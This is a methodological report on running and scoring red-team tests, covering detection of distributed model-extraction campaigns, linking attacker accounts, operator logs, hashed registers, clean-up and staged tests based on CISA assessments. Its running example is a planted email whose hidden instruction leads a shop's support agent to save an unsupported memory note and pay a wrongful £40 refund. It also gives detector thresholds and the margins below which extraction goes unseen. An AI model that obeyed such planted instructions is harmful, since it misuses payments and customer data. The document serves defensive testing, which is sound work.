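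Both governments call distillation legitimate and useful, but the US agencies object to evading regional restrictions and breaking the providers' terms of use. A detector can't settle that dispute, because even if it shows that 50 accounts work together, somebody still has to find out who runs them and whether they are allowed to.

### Finding accounts that work together

Researchers examined sequences of queries to detect attacks before chatbots existed. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, used the distances between one user's successive queries to look for signs of model theft. In 2020 Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared each new image sent to a classifier with earlier ones, to catch attackers submitting slight variations of the same image. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers who adapt can get past such defences.

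PRADA also performed poorly in a later test on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that its original method flagged 51.6 per cent of harmless users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, which is about as accurate as guessing at random.

Their own detector does not use account information. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how much a window of 1,500 queries differs from earlier harmless traffic. Across 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, it flagged 0.3 per cent of harmless windows. It caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries came from the attacker, 93.7 per cent of those in which one in ten did, and 59.0 per cent of those in which one in 20 did. In a separate test with windows of only 100 queries, the detection rate at one in 20 was 1.2 per cent.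 The detector also cannot identify which accounts an analyst should investigate.

The false-alarm rate was higher in a harder test. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of detector on real chat traffic. Its threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6 per cent. Honest users also send similar queries at the same time, for instance when hundreds of students get the same homework, and their interests change from month to month.

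Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics deviate from normal traffic in the same direction, and compares the most coherent group with those of past weeks. In the main experiments, each of 50 simulated attackers sent no more queries than a typical user. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none on the development data. Processing a week of data took about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor.

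These results depend heavily on the attackers' share of the accounts, which was between 14 and 50 per cent. At 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that had both a usable false-alarm rate and useful power. An attacker with 50 of 10,000 accounts would have a share of only 0.5 per cent.

One of the detectors also raised false alarms about harmless testing. When a few simulated customers ran a standard set of maths questions through the model, it raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as it did for theft by distillation.

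Khilar also derives a square-root law for the content of queries, much like the one for the number of events. Suppose an attacker sends 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks, and ordinary users would devote 1.48 per cent of theirs to the topic the attacker wants. At that rate, about 290 of the attacker's queries would be on the topic. The attacker could add about 51 more before even a test applied to the right accounts could be expected to detect the excess.

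Defenders have a much better chance of finding a campaign's accounts if they already know some of them. Given 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the whole campaign. The conditions were favourable, because the method was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen with the test data.

The timing of requests can also help link accounts run by the same attacker, as Khilar showed in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). If eight programs share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request from another account, at most eight accounts are busy at once. When one stops, another soon starts, a pattern that 40 independent customers don't produce.

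Khilar tested the idea on three hours of logs from the hosting platform whose traffic Nixon and colleagues analysed. The logs contained no known campaign, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to the real accounts. For the four kinds of group in the main comparison, the method started from a fifth of a group's accounts and ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 after 20 minutes. It wrongly flagged at most 4 per cent of random groups of real accounts.

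Even with an AUC of 0.94, an average of about 180 out of 3,000 innocent accounts would rank above a given member of the group. When the search had no known accounts to start from, it failed to find the simulated ring of accounts in any of the three hours. Some ways of sharing accounts leave no distinctive timing.

Timing also can't be used to determine purpose, because a company that spreads its own work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a campaign. In one hour of the real logs, Khilar found 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. One program was probably assigning the requests to each account in turn, but nobody outside the platform can tell whether it was allowed to. If honest groups like this outnumber campaigns ten to one, only one alarm in 11 will be for a campaign.

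### Testing linkage with declared accounts

The easiest way to test linkage is to follow Khilar's example and add simulated accounts to a copy of old logs. The researcher finalizes the detector and writes down the expected results before running it. Khilar did this for the timing study, in which 52 of 68 predictions held. As with the simulated refunds, this method does not test the analysts, so a red team also needs a live test.

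In a live test the accounts are declared, which means that the control team and a named contact at the provider have the full list, while the analysts do not. A test with 20 accounts could go as follows:

1. The control team opens the accounts and records everything they have in common, such as a payment card, a network address, a sign-up date or similar wording. If all 20 share a card, finding them may show only that somebody checks cards.
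2. The testers choose a harmless task that resembles extraction, such as collecting answers to a public set of maths questions. Nobody trains a model on the answers, and the testers delete them afterwards.
3. The control team writes down which links the analysts should find, and by when.
4. A second group of accounts does ordinary shared work for an invented company. If the analysts report both groups as theft, they can recognise accounts that work together but not misuse.
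5. If nobody has linked the first group by an agreed date, the control team gives the analysts four of its accounts as a leg-up and asks them to find the others.

Suppose the analysts then name 15 more accounts, of which 12 belong to the test. They have found three quarters of the remaining 16 test accounts and wrongly named three real customers. The control team should report this result separately from anything the analysts found without help. It should also record when the first alert about any test account came, when somebody first connected two of the test accounts, and when the analysts finished their list. If the first alert came quickly but nobody connected two accounts for weeks, that would suggest that the shop or the provider needs better ways to link accounts rather than more sensitive alarms.

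The test has to include the organisation that can link the requests. If the testers pose as 20 of the shop's customers, the model provider receives all their requests through the shop's own account, and only the shop can link them unless it passes on an identifier for each customer. If the testers open 20 accounts with the provider, they are testing the provider's staff.

In the second case, the provider's written consent must also allow one owner to hold all these accounts and collect the answers, up to a stated volume. The provider also has to decide what happens when its automatic defences ban the test accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, so a few banned test accounts would attract no attention. Khilar quotes another report in which a provider's classifiers often ban distillation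 accounts in less than two hours, so the test could be over before any analyst had seen it.

The provider can let each ban take effect and send the control team its time and reason, which tests the defences as they normally work. Or it can record the ban it would have made and leave the account open, which gives the analysts time to find the other accounts in the attack. The two sides need to choose before the test, because an account that stays open under the second arrangement has not necessarily escaped detection.

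To protect real customers, the provider should check any account outside the declared list before acting on the analysts' suspicions, and tell the control team only how many such accounts there were. If the test covers several providers, each must consent separately and agree on what it may share with the others.

After a test, the provider should remove the test traffic from its baseline data, because leaving it in could make the next real campaign harder to find. When Liu and colleagues let attack queries make up 1 per cent of their supposedly harmless reference data, detection at an attacker share of one in 20 fell from 59.7 to 31.0 per cent.

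## Recording the red team's own traces

Removing test traffic from a baseline requires knowing exactly which requests belonged to the test. The control team needs the same information to score the defenders. Suppose the shop's analysts report nine suspicious events, six of which were the testers' work. The analysts found half of the testers' actions if there were 12, but only a tenth if there were 60. The total can't be worked out from the analysts' reports, because those cover only what somebody noticed.

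The count has to include failed attempts, because even a refused refund request may raise an alarm. The European Commission's rules for financial firms require testers to report the techniques and attack paths that failed as well as those that worked.

### The operator log

A text file may be enough to record a short test. *Introducing RedELK* (2019), by the security company Outflank, explains why a text file fails in operations that last for months and use many attack servers, each with its own logs. Outflank built RedELK to copy those logs into one searchable database. In *RedELK Part 3*, Outflank's demonstration against an invented waffle company, the database held 640 events from two attack servers. One search found the only time the testers had used PsExec, a tool for running programs on another Windows computer.

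Ghostwriter, a platform for managing red-team work, logs each action as a separate entry. According to its maker, SpecterOps, a new entry starts with the current time in UTC and the operator's username. The other standard fields are the source and destination addresses, the tool or command, a description, the output and any comments. SpecterOps' *Ghostwriter v6.3.0 and CLI v1.0.0* (2026) added the option to attach evidence files and a replayable recording of the tester's terminal to an entry.

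The log must also include any help the testers received. SpecterOps uses the military term "white card" for a simulated event, such as starting a test as if the testers had already broken in. If the control team gives the testers a clerk's password, it would be unfair to fault the analysts for missing a theft, because none took place.

To measure detection, the testers need two more fields, one for the removal status of each artefact and one for the expected telemetry, the records that an action should produce. They fill in the expected telemetry before they act, because afterwards they could just list whatever records turned up.

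The record of an attack on an AI system needs further fields. An ordinary command usually does much the same thing each time, so the command and its target describe the action fairly well. But the support agent's response to a message also depends on the model version, the documents it retrieves, its stored notes and chance. Sinha and colleagues describe most open-source AI red-teaming tools as research code, often without regular maintenance, and recommend building logging and reproducibility into such tools.

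The log for the planted email about limescale described earlier might look like this. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 3 March, 10:14:05 | 14 April, 09:32:40 | 6 May, 14:06:10 |
| Operator | Tester A | Tester B | Tester B |
| Source identity | Test email address 7 | Test customer 12 | Test customer 12 |
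| Target | Support mailbox | Support agent | Support agent |
| Action | Email a question with a planted instruction | Ask about limescale | Ask for a refund on order 8841 |
| Expected telemetry | Mail log; indexing log the next day | Agent log with a document search and a new note | Agent log; payment record |
| Prompt and output | Full email and a clerk's reply | Full conversation | Full conversation |
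| Model version | No model involved | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Sampling settings | None | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7 |
| Session identifier | Message 301 | Chat 512 | Chat 774 |
| Retrieved documents | None | Document 456 (the email), with its hash | Returns policy, with its hash |
| Tool calls | None | Document search; save note | Order lookup; refund of £40 |
| Memory changes | None | Note 88 added: no return needed | None; agent read note 88 |
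| Artefacts created | Email; document 456 | Note 88 | Refund and its accounting entry |
| Removal status on 8 May | Both still in place | Still in place | £40 to be repaid to the shop |

Tester B can see only her own messages and the agent's replies. The control team adds the retrieved documents, tool calls and memory changes from its full-text records for the test accounts. It should mark these additions as its own, so that nobody mistakes a tester's guess about the agent's behaviour for a record of what the agent did.

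### Matching the log to alerts

By 8 May the blue team has two records that might be related to the test. At 14:07 on 6 May, the fraud-detection tool reported a £40 refund for a kettle that nobody had returned. At 10:30 on 8 May, an accountant asked about a similar refund. The control team compares both with the log.

| Log entry | What the defenders have | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
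| 1 | No alert; mail and indexing logs deleted after 30 days | The control team's saved copies show that the email arrived and entered the index | Recorded at the time, but nobody noticed |
| 2 | Agent log, no alert | Chat number and document agree | Recorded, but nobody noticed |
| 3 | Fraud alert, 6 May, 14:07 | Order 8835; 59 minutes before the test refund | Unrelated |
| 3 | Accountant's question, 8 May, 10:30 | Order 8841; two days after the test refund | Match |

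The fraud tool raised its alert at 13:07 UTC, before the tester had asked for anything. The alert looks like a detection within a minute because the tool shows British Summer Time, an hour ahead of UTC. The alert also has another customer's order number. The control team therefore lets the analysts investigate the refund, which may be real fraud. The correct time to detect for entry 3 is about 43 hours.

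Closeness in time would be weak evidence that a test action caused an alert, even if all the clocks agreed. If the shop's tools raise 24 unrelated alerts a day at random moments, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one will occur in the ten minutes after any given test action. In a test with 50 actions, about eight would have an unrelated alert in that window. A match should therefore rest on a shared detail, such as an order number, a session or a file's hash. If only the times agree, the control team should record the match as unresolved.

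The control team can't leave all the checking until the end, as the first row of the table shows. The team needs to look for the expected telemetry within days of each action and save a copy before the shop's normal deletion date. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the analysts overlooked a record or never had one.

After an EU test, the testers have four weeks to deliver their report. The defenders, known as the blue team, read it and submit their own within ten weeks of the end of the attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks them to place their actions alongside the testers' timeline, then search their logs for the attack steps they missed. They may find, for example, that a system recorded an attack but wasn't yet connected to the company's monitoring.

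This sequence helps the defenders learn, but it lets hindsight affect what they remember. An analyst who reads about order 8841 may sincerely remember doubting it. The control team should therefore save the blue team's alerts and tickets before handing over the testers' report. The ECB's examples of evidence include ticket numbers and the times staff opened the tickets, which would help separate a doubt somebody recorded in May from one remembered in July.

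Other tools record more of what happens between an action and its discovery. VECTR, a platform for purple teaming, stores the times when testers start, pause, stop or abandon an attack, as SRA's *VECTR Fundamentals* (2026) explains. It also records the outcome for each defensive tool separately, so the shop could see that its mail filter missed the email even if another tool caught it. In Ghostwriter, the control team can compare the time of an alert with the time the defenders asked whether it was part of the test. SpecterOps suggests that a gap of several hours may point to late notifications or a backlog.

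The testers may also see signs that someone is investigating them. In Outflank's demonstration, RedELK filtered nearly 9,000 records of visits to the attack servers down to 44, mainly by excluding known internet scanners. A person still had to judge whether any of the 44 came from the defenders. The EU rules require testers to report any blue-team activity they know of, and these reports can reveal an investigation that the analysts never wrote down.

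### Markers and the sealed register

The testers can make their material easier to find by adding a marker, such as an invented reference number in the planted email. A search for that number finds every exact copy, including copies in places the testers didn't expect. If the email appears in an answer to a real customer, the control team can trace it within minutes.

A marker that openly mentions the test would reveal it, and even a harmless-looking number is a problem if the testers use it everywhere. An analyst who found the number in one email could search for it and uncover the whole test. The shop would then learn little about whether she could have connected the pieces from ordinary evidence.

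It is safer to give each artefact a different marker that resembles the shop's normal reference numbers. A sealed register should list every artefact, test account and marker, and what each marker means. If the control team holds the register, the testers can't quietly change it afterwards, and the control team can look up a suspicious email at any hour. The control team should still check the operator log before treating the email as part of the test, because a real attacker who learned of a marker could copy it.

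The control team might itself be tempted to alter the register, for instance to make the shop's defences look better. A cryptographic hash protects against this:

1. Before the attack, the control team adds a long random string to the register and computes the hash of the whole file.
2. It gives the hash to someone outside both teams, such as an auditor, who notes the date.
3. After the test, it hands over the register. The auditor computes the hash again and compares the two.

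A mismatch between the hashes reveals any change to the register. The random string prevents anyone who sees the hash from using it to check guesses about the register's contents. The auditor must accept only one hash for each version, because a control team that submitted several could later reveal whichever register suited it.

The operator log grows every day, so it needs a new hash each evening. Each day's file can include the previous day's hash, so nobody can replace an early file without changing all the later hashes. SpecterOps's Ghostwriter lets users edit and delete entries, but it also lets them export the log as a simple table, which the control team could hash and lodge in this way. Screenshots and recordings need their own hashes.

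A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was deposited, but not that it was complete or true when it was deposited. If a tester leaves an embarrassing mistake out of the log, the hash will still match. The control team can look for such omissions by comparing the log with the attack servers' automatic records.

### Removing what the test left behind

Files and accounts are fairly easy to remove because each has a name and a known location. The testers delete the file or disable the account, then check that it is gone. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires them to list any artefacts that might remain so the firm can remove them. Leftover tools could create a security risk or confuse a later investigation. The guidance suggests describing artefacts by details such as file names, hashes, network addresses and email subjects.

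These descriptions would identify the planted email but would be much less useful for finding what the AI system made from it. After the shop deletes the email, document 456 may remain in the search index, which holds its own copies of passages and often lists of numbers representing their meaning. Somebody has to delete those entries or rebuild the index. The tester can then ask about limescale again while the control team checks which documents the agent retrieves. The agent's reply alone would be a poor check, because the model might ignore the planted instruction by chance.

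Agent memory is harder to clean because the agent writes notes in its own words. Note 88 contains no marker, and a search for the email's text won't find it. Part of the instruction could also remain in a later summary. To find every note that came from the email, the control team needs the record of origins that Shah and Kathrotia propose. Deleting all of test customer 12's notes would be simpler, and safe as long as the agent doesn't share notes between customers.

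A cache stores earlier answers so that the system can reuse them without running the model again. The shop may therefore keep sending customers an answer based on document 456 after deleting the document from the index. Clearing the caches solves this if the shop knows about all of them, including any that its providers run.

Traces in training data are the hardest to remove. If the shop has used the test conversations to adapt its model, deleting them from the dataset doesn't undo their effect on the model's weights. The shop would have to return to an earlier version or train again without those conversations. It can avoid the problem by excluding the test accounts from training data before the test begins.

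Restoring a back-up can bring back any of these artefacts. The EU rules require a procedure for restoring back-ups that may contain the testers' tools. At the shop, an engineer who restored the April index in September would also restore document 456. The register of artefacts therefore has to last at least as long as the oldest back-up from the test.

The ECB prefers to delay the clean-up until the two teams have replayed the attack, but the planted email could affect real customers in the meantime. The shop can remove it from the live index straight away and keep a copy for the replay.

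The defenders can also test how complete the register is. The ECB asks them to report leftovers, including when and where they found each one and whether the testers had told them about it. If they independently find ten leftovers and the register lists nine of them, the register may be missing roughly one in ten overall. The estimate is crude, since the defenders are more likely to find conspicuous leftovers.

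Log entries are artefacts too, but the testers should not alter or delete them. The blue team needs them to work out what it missed, and a gap in the logs might lead a later investigator to suspect a real intruder. CISA's red team chose to leave logs in place. After the test, the shop can explain the entries without changing them by adding a note that identifies the test accounts and dates.

### Repeating an attack

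After fixing a weakness, the shop will want to try the attack again. SRA treats repeatability as a basic property of a test case in VECTR, because a company that runs the same test twice can see whether its defences have improved. But sending an AI agent an exact copy of the original message may not reproduce the attack.

Random sampling is one obstacle to confirming a repair. If a planted instruction works in 30 per cent of attempts, a single repeat will fail 70 per cent of the time even if the shop has changed nothing. Ten failures in a row would be better evidence, but an attack that still worked a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one series out of 18. The log should therefore give the number of attempts as well as successes.

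The other obstacle is that the system changes. Between entries 2 and 3, the provider replaced version 3.1 of the model with version 3.2. If the old version is no longer available, the shop can't repeat the conversation of 14 April exactly, whatever temperature it chooses. The documents and the agent's memory will have changed as well.

The shop can still retest detection by sending the recorded refund request from entry 3 through a test copy of the payment system and checking whether the fraud tool now raises an alert. To learn whether the new model would make the same request, the shop has to run repeated attempts with the model itself. Keeping the two tests separate prevents the shop from crediting its analysts or its fraud tool with an improvement that came from a model update.

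### Protecting the testers' own data

A complete record of the test would be valuable to a criminal. RedELK collects commands, screenshots, recorded keystrokes and files that the testers have copied from their target. Keeping all this in one place makes the test easier to supervise, but an intruder would have to break into only one server to get it all.

Records of AI tests also contain working attack prompts, which may remain useful to an attacker long after the test because many model weaknesses have no complete fix. The red team should store these prompts separately from the summary its managers read, and keep passwords out of the operator log. A log entry can refer to a password by number while the password stays in an encrypted store.

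Each person's access should depend on their task. RedELK's documentation describes a read-only view that lets the control team follow the test without being able to alter the records. The ECB wants strict control over copies of the test reports, with a register of every copy and its recipient. A code name gives the firm less protection in an operator log, because the firm's addresses and order numbers would still identify it.

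A tester who pastes part of the report into an online chatbot creates a copy outside the register. Ghostwriter's 2026 version includes a small language model that checks writing style on the user's own system, so the text does not go to another company.

At the end of the test, the testers give the shop a secure list of the accounts they compromised, so that it can change the passwords. The testers then delete their own copies. They can't delete everything right away, because the ECB also wants a log of all their actions for the replay, as evidence and for future reference. The shop could keep the log and the register of artefacts, delete customers' conversations once both teams have agreed on the matches, and set a date for destroying the rest.

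## Tests that start quietly and grow louder

The operator log shows which actions the defenders missed, but not how close they came to noticing them. If the testers at the kitchen-appliance shop work quietly for 12 weeks and nobody reports anything, the shop learns only that its staff miss actions that quiet. It doesn't learn how much bolder the testers could have been before someone noticed.

A staged test narrows down how obvious an attack must be before someone notices it. The testers first act covertly, as a patient attacker would, and then act more and more openly until someone responds. A hearing test works similarly, with a tone that gets louder until the patient raises a hand. If the shop's staff miss five wrongful refunds a day but question ten, they start to notice somewhere between five and ten.

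The louder actions are called measurable events. Before performing each one, the testers write down where it should show up and how the defenders should respond. A patient attacker would avoid most of these actions, so the loud stage is somewhat less realistic, but it lets the testers learn what the defenders can see.

CISA has published detailed accounts of three assessments of this kind. All three took place before 2025 and tested ordinary computer networks, not AI systems, but their method is useful here.

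### Thirteen events in two networks

In 2022, a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure asked CISA to test it. CISA (2023) reports that over three months its red team spread covertly through several of the organisation's sites. The trusted agents had named two sensitive systems as targets. A two-factor authentication prompt kept the team out of one, and the team ran out of time to try its plan for the other. During this stage, nobody asked CISA whether any suspicious activity belonged to the test.

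The team then carried out 13 measurable events. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes an assessment at another critical infrastructure organisation in which the team used much the same events.

| Event | Reaction in the 2022 test | Reaction in the test reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan computers inside the network for open connections | None | None to the scan itself |
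| List all accounts and computers | Listing stopped before it finished; computer isolated and sent for forensic examination | Staff identified the listing tool and temporarily blocked one of the testers' domains |
| Send 1 GB of invented sensitive data outside | None | First attempt probably blocked; staff acted hours after the second |
| Connect a workstation to an outside computer without encryption | None | Staff blocked the traffic but apparently did not identify the workstation |
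| Lock several administrators' accounts | None | Accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically |
| Create local administrator accounts on a workstation and a server (two events) | None | Automatic removal of administrator rights; no detection |
| Create an account with control of the whole network | None | None at first, because the alert was off; an alert on the second attempt |
| Move between computers with an administrator's account (two events) | None | None identified |
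| Connect the central login server to an outside computer | None | None identified |
| Put a well-known malicious file on the central login server | Antivirus software removed it | Protection software removed it |
| Simulate ransomware without encrypting files | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it; staff found every affected computer |

The organisation in the 2022 test reacted to three of the 13 events, although it had strong outer defences. CISA's team found no easily exploitable service across more than three million internet addresses and couldn't crack the password of any of 610 service accounts. These defences were little evidence that the organisation's staff would notice an intruder who had got in.

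The reactions also don't follow a simple scale of loudness. In 2022, the organisation isolated a computer that was listing accounts, but it did not react to a gigabyte of data leaving the network or to a new account with control over everything. A network has many detectors, each with its own threshold, so a series of different events shows which detectors work. To find one detector's threshold, testers have to repeat the same kind of event at several levels.

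CISA's team came closest to this with the data transfer in the test reported in 2024. A web proxy, a server that passes traffic to the outside, probably blocked the first attempt to send 1 GB. The team then got all the data out in blocks of 100 MB. If the proxy enforced a size limit, that limit was between 100 MB and 1 GB. Ten blocks of 100 MB still add up to a gigabyte, so a proxy that kept a running total for each computer could have stopped the second attempt too.

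Hours later, the organisation blocked the domain the testers were using and removed their access to the computer. It is unclear which of the two attempts prompted this. A longer gap between them, or a different computer for each, would have made the response easier to interpret.

### What counts as a response

According to the summary of the 2022 test, the organisation did not detect the team's activity at any point, even when the team tried to trigger a response. That is hard to reconcile with the three reactions in the table. According to the report's more cautious findings, most of the loud events failed to provoke a response.

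The disagreement may be partly about what counts as detection. Antivirus software removed the malicious file automatically, and ordinary users reported the simulated ransomware. But the organisation also isolated a computer and sent it for forensic examination, which it is unlikely to have done without detecting something.

The test reported in 2024 raises the same problem. When the testers created local administrator accounts, an automatic policy removed the administrator rights, but nobody seems to have asked who had created the accounts. The organisation could call this a success, but CISA could call it a failure because the intruder remained free to try something else. A control team can avoid this argument by recording separately whether a control blocked the action, whether a system raised an alert, whether a person read the alert, and what that person did.

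The organisation had set up an alert for new accounts with control of the whole network, but it was disabled when the testers created one. The testers and trusted agents discovered this when they compared notes. The organisation then turned the alert on, the testers repeated the event, and the trusted agents sent them a screenshot of the alert. The record needs a separate entry for each attempt, because the first shows the defences as they were, while the second shows that the alert works but not that an analyst would act on it.

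CISA's team could not see everything the organisation did in response, and it had no white team (referees) to help judge the reactions. Where it recorded "None identified", the organisation may therefore have responded without the testers knowing. The shop's control team is better placed to see responses if it can read the blue team's tickets as they come in.

The expected responses need checking as well. The 2022 table is a good model because it lists expected detection points and reactions for every event, but some of the reactions seem to be in the wrong row. For example, the reaction listed for the locked administrator accounts is to trace the source of a data transfer. A control team that scored its analysts against that entry would mark a sensible response as wrong. Someone who did not write the plan should read it before the test begins.

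### When the defenders notice early

In the test reported in 2024, the defenders began responding during the quiet stage. CISA's team got in through a backdoor that was probably left over from an earlier security test. The team immediately told the trusted agents, and CISA officially notified the organisation so that it could fix the problem. The defenders started hunting for intruders, took the affected website off the public internet and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they removed the testers from all but four computers.

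In their best piece of detective work, the defenders noticed someone using an administrator's key, a file that serves as a password, to log in to several computers at unusual times and for unusual lengths of time. The key was genuine, so a search for known malicious files would not have exposed the intruder. The defenders recognised the misuse only because they knew how people normally used the key. However, CISA reports that they detected much of the activity in that part of the network after it notified them, so they might not have noticed the misuse without a warning.

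Eventually the testers and trusted agents agreed that the defenders would switch to a monitoring mode, reporting what they saw but no longer blocking it. This allowed the test to continue, but the later results could show only whether the defenders noticed an action, not whether they could have stopped it. The control team should mark which results came before the defenders had any warning and which came after.

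A test can also continue after the testers are caught if they are given a leg-up, such as access to another computer. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) describes two assessments that CISA ran at the same time with nearly identical methods, one at a water utility and one at a government organisation. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt*, reports that the utility's staff quarantined the first three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The trusted agents then gave the testers access to a computer like the ones they had lost. The testers got further into the network before the defenders caught them again, close to the systems that control physical equipment.

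At the government organisation, the security staff received low- and medium-severity alerts about the test and did not respond. Thousands of false alarms, some ranked as more serious, obscured the real ones. CISA's testers knew the alerts had arrived because they had access to the security staff's email. Without that access, they could not have told whether the staff had ignored the alerts or never received them.

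So the same actions were obvious at one organisation and easy to miss at the other. The shop can borrow a list of events from somebody else's test, but it can't assume its own staff will notice the same event first.

### When getting louder is not enough

CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessment of a government agency, described earlier, also had a louder stage. Once the team had achieved its initial goals, it imitated a wider range of attackers, many of them less skilled, to attract the defenders' attention. Five months into the test, CISA told the agency's security operations centre about it. Until then, the centre had not asked about any of the activity and did not appear to be investigating it.

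The louder stage therefore never became loud enough for the centre to respond. CISA describes this stage only in general terms, without a list of events like the 13 in the other two tests, so it is hard to say how loud it became.

Although the security centre reported nothing, the agency's system administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour that the testers had caused. The centre did not know about their investigation. Protection software also quarantined several of the testers' tools, but checking that software's alerts was not always part of the centre's daily routine. The agency had much of the evidence it needed, but in different places. A control team that counts only the security centre's reports will miss such failures of communication and may recommend buying another detector.

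The testers also produced a very loud event by accident when a fault in one of their programs generated 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon. None of the agency's tools flagged it as unusual, although it was eight times as much data as CISA's planned transfers in the other tests. If spread over five hours, the traffic would average about 3.6 megabits a second, roughly the rate of a video stream. A general limit on speed might not catch that, but a baseline for the particular computer could. Nobody had written down an expected response, but the agency still learned that its tools could miss a very large transfer.

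CISA's team left the system logs in place but changed the dates on files, and analysts who trusted those dates misjudged when the breach had happened. The tested agency's policy was to keep logs for only 60–90 days, so after five months it would already have deleted those from the first two or three months, the quietest part of the test.

The agency's defenders were used to catching their own internal red team, which relied on particular methods. CISA's team used different methods and evaded nearly all of the agency's detection. When the defenders found one of the team's tools, they wrote rules that uncovered several similar files but none of the other six families of tools.

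A series of measurable events could create the same habit, because analysts who saw an identical series every year would become good at recognising those events. The shop should keep the levels the same so that it can compare years, but change the accounts, wording and timing.

During the three months of open work that followed, CISA withheld the names of affected computers, files and domains, so the tested agency had to develop its own ways of finding the intrusion instead of searching for a list of names. CISA reports that the defenders responded faster to known methods and detected some methods they had previously missed.

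### Choosing the order

According to the ECB, the European rules for testing financial firms require testers to consider each scenario's likelihood of detection when deciding its timing and place in the order.

Suppose a test has three scenarios, with a 10, 40 and 80 per cent chance of detection. Once the defenders detect one, they are on guard for the rest. If the testers start with the quietest scenario, the defenders are always unwarned for the first, and have a 90 per cent chance of being unwarned for the second and a 54 per cent chance for the third. On average, the testers run 2.44 scenarios against unwarned defenders. If they start with the loudest and work down, the average is 1.32. As long as the chances of detection are independent, going from the least to the most detectable scenario always gives the highest average.

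The ECB also allows testers to run scenarios in parallel. This saves time, but an analyst who discovers one scenario may find the others while investigating it.

Growing louder can distort the result in two ways. An analyst might respond to the fourth event because the first three had already made her suspicious, which would make the shop look more alert than it is. Or she might come to see the gradual increase as normal and ignore an event she would have questioned if it had occurred without the earlier ones. The testers can reduce both effects by leaving gaps between events and using new accounts for each one. They can't eliminate either effect, so the report on the test should give the order and dates of the events.

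### Six events for the support agent

After a covert stage, the shop could run the six events below. Every account, order and outside address belongs to the control team, and all customer data is invented. The sequence is a guess about which events the staff are most likely to notice.

| Event | Expected detection point | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five test customers each ask the agent once about an order that isn't theirs | Saved replies, which should contain refusals | A developer notes the refusals at the weekly review; no further action |
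| 2. A test email leads the agent to save a harmless but unsupported note about a test customer | Memory log, with the email as the source | A developer questions the note at the weekly review, traces it to the email and removes both |
| 3. The agent pays one £40 refund to a test customer who has returned nothing | Payment record and fraud-detection tool | An accountant or fraud analyst asks about it within two working days |
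| 4. One test customer receives 30 refusals in an hour | Count of refusals for each account | An analyst reads the conversation the same day and restricts the account |
| 5. Test customers submit 20 refund claims in an hour | The shop's hourly refund alarm | An analyst holds the payments within an hour and looks for links between the accounts |
| 6. The agent emails a list of 500 invented customers to an outside address | Outgoing mail filter and log of tool calls | Security staff suspend the agent's email tool within 15 minutes and find out what was sent |

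The first event should cause hardly any reaction. If the blue team declares an emergency over five refused questions, the organization has a false-alarm problem, and its staff may soon be too busy to handle the later events. The last event, which resembles CISA's transfer of fake data, should be so obvious that a lack of response would point to a basic fault, such as a mail filter that doesn't cover the agent.

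If the agent refuses to email the list, the shop has learned something good about the model but nothing about its staff. The control team can then send the email directly through the agent's tool and record this as a leg-up. The log won't contain the conversation that would normally come before such an email, so the control team should not expect an analyst to find one.

After each event, the control team might wait twice as long as the expected response should take. The two events that depend on a weekly review would need about two weeks each, and the other four would need about eight working days in total. The whole series would take between five and six weeks, leaving about half of a 12-week test for the covert stage.

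Suppose the staff miss the unsupported note, question the £40 refund, miss the 30 refusals and respond correctly to the last two events. The shop then knows that its accountants and its refund alarm work, but that nobody is watching the agent's memory or counting its refusals. It can add a counter for refusals and repeat the fourth event, as CISA did after its client turned on the disabled alert. Six events are far too few to calculate a precise detection rate, but they can show the shop where to look for faults.

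### Published tests of AI systems

A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of an AI system that began covertly and then deliberately became conspicuous to see when the defenders would respond. Such tests may exist, since companies rarely publish results that expose their own weaknesses.

Some guidance for AI agents divides testing into stages, but for a different purpose. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a red-team stage, which uses measures such as how often attacks succeed, followed by "shadow mode", where the agent receives real inputs but can't change anything outside. The shop could use shadow mode to collect a baseline before scheduling its six events. Shadow mode would not replace the events, because the accountant can't question a refund that the agent was never able to pay.

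*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording everything an agent does during a red-team session, including its tool calls and what it reads from and writes to memory. The control team needs those records to check the detection points in the table. The guide also advises turning every successful attack into an automatic test that each new version of the agent must pass. Such tests can show that the agent now resists an attack, but they don't involve the people who are supposed to notice attacks.

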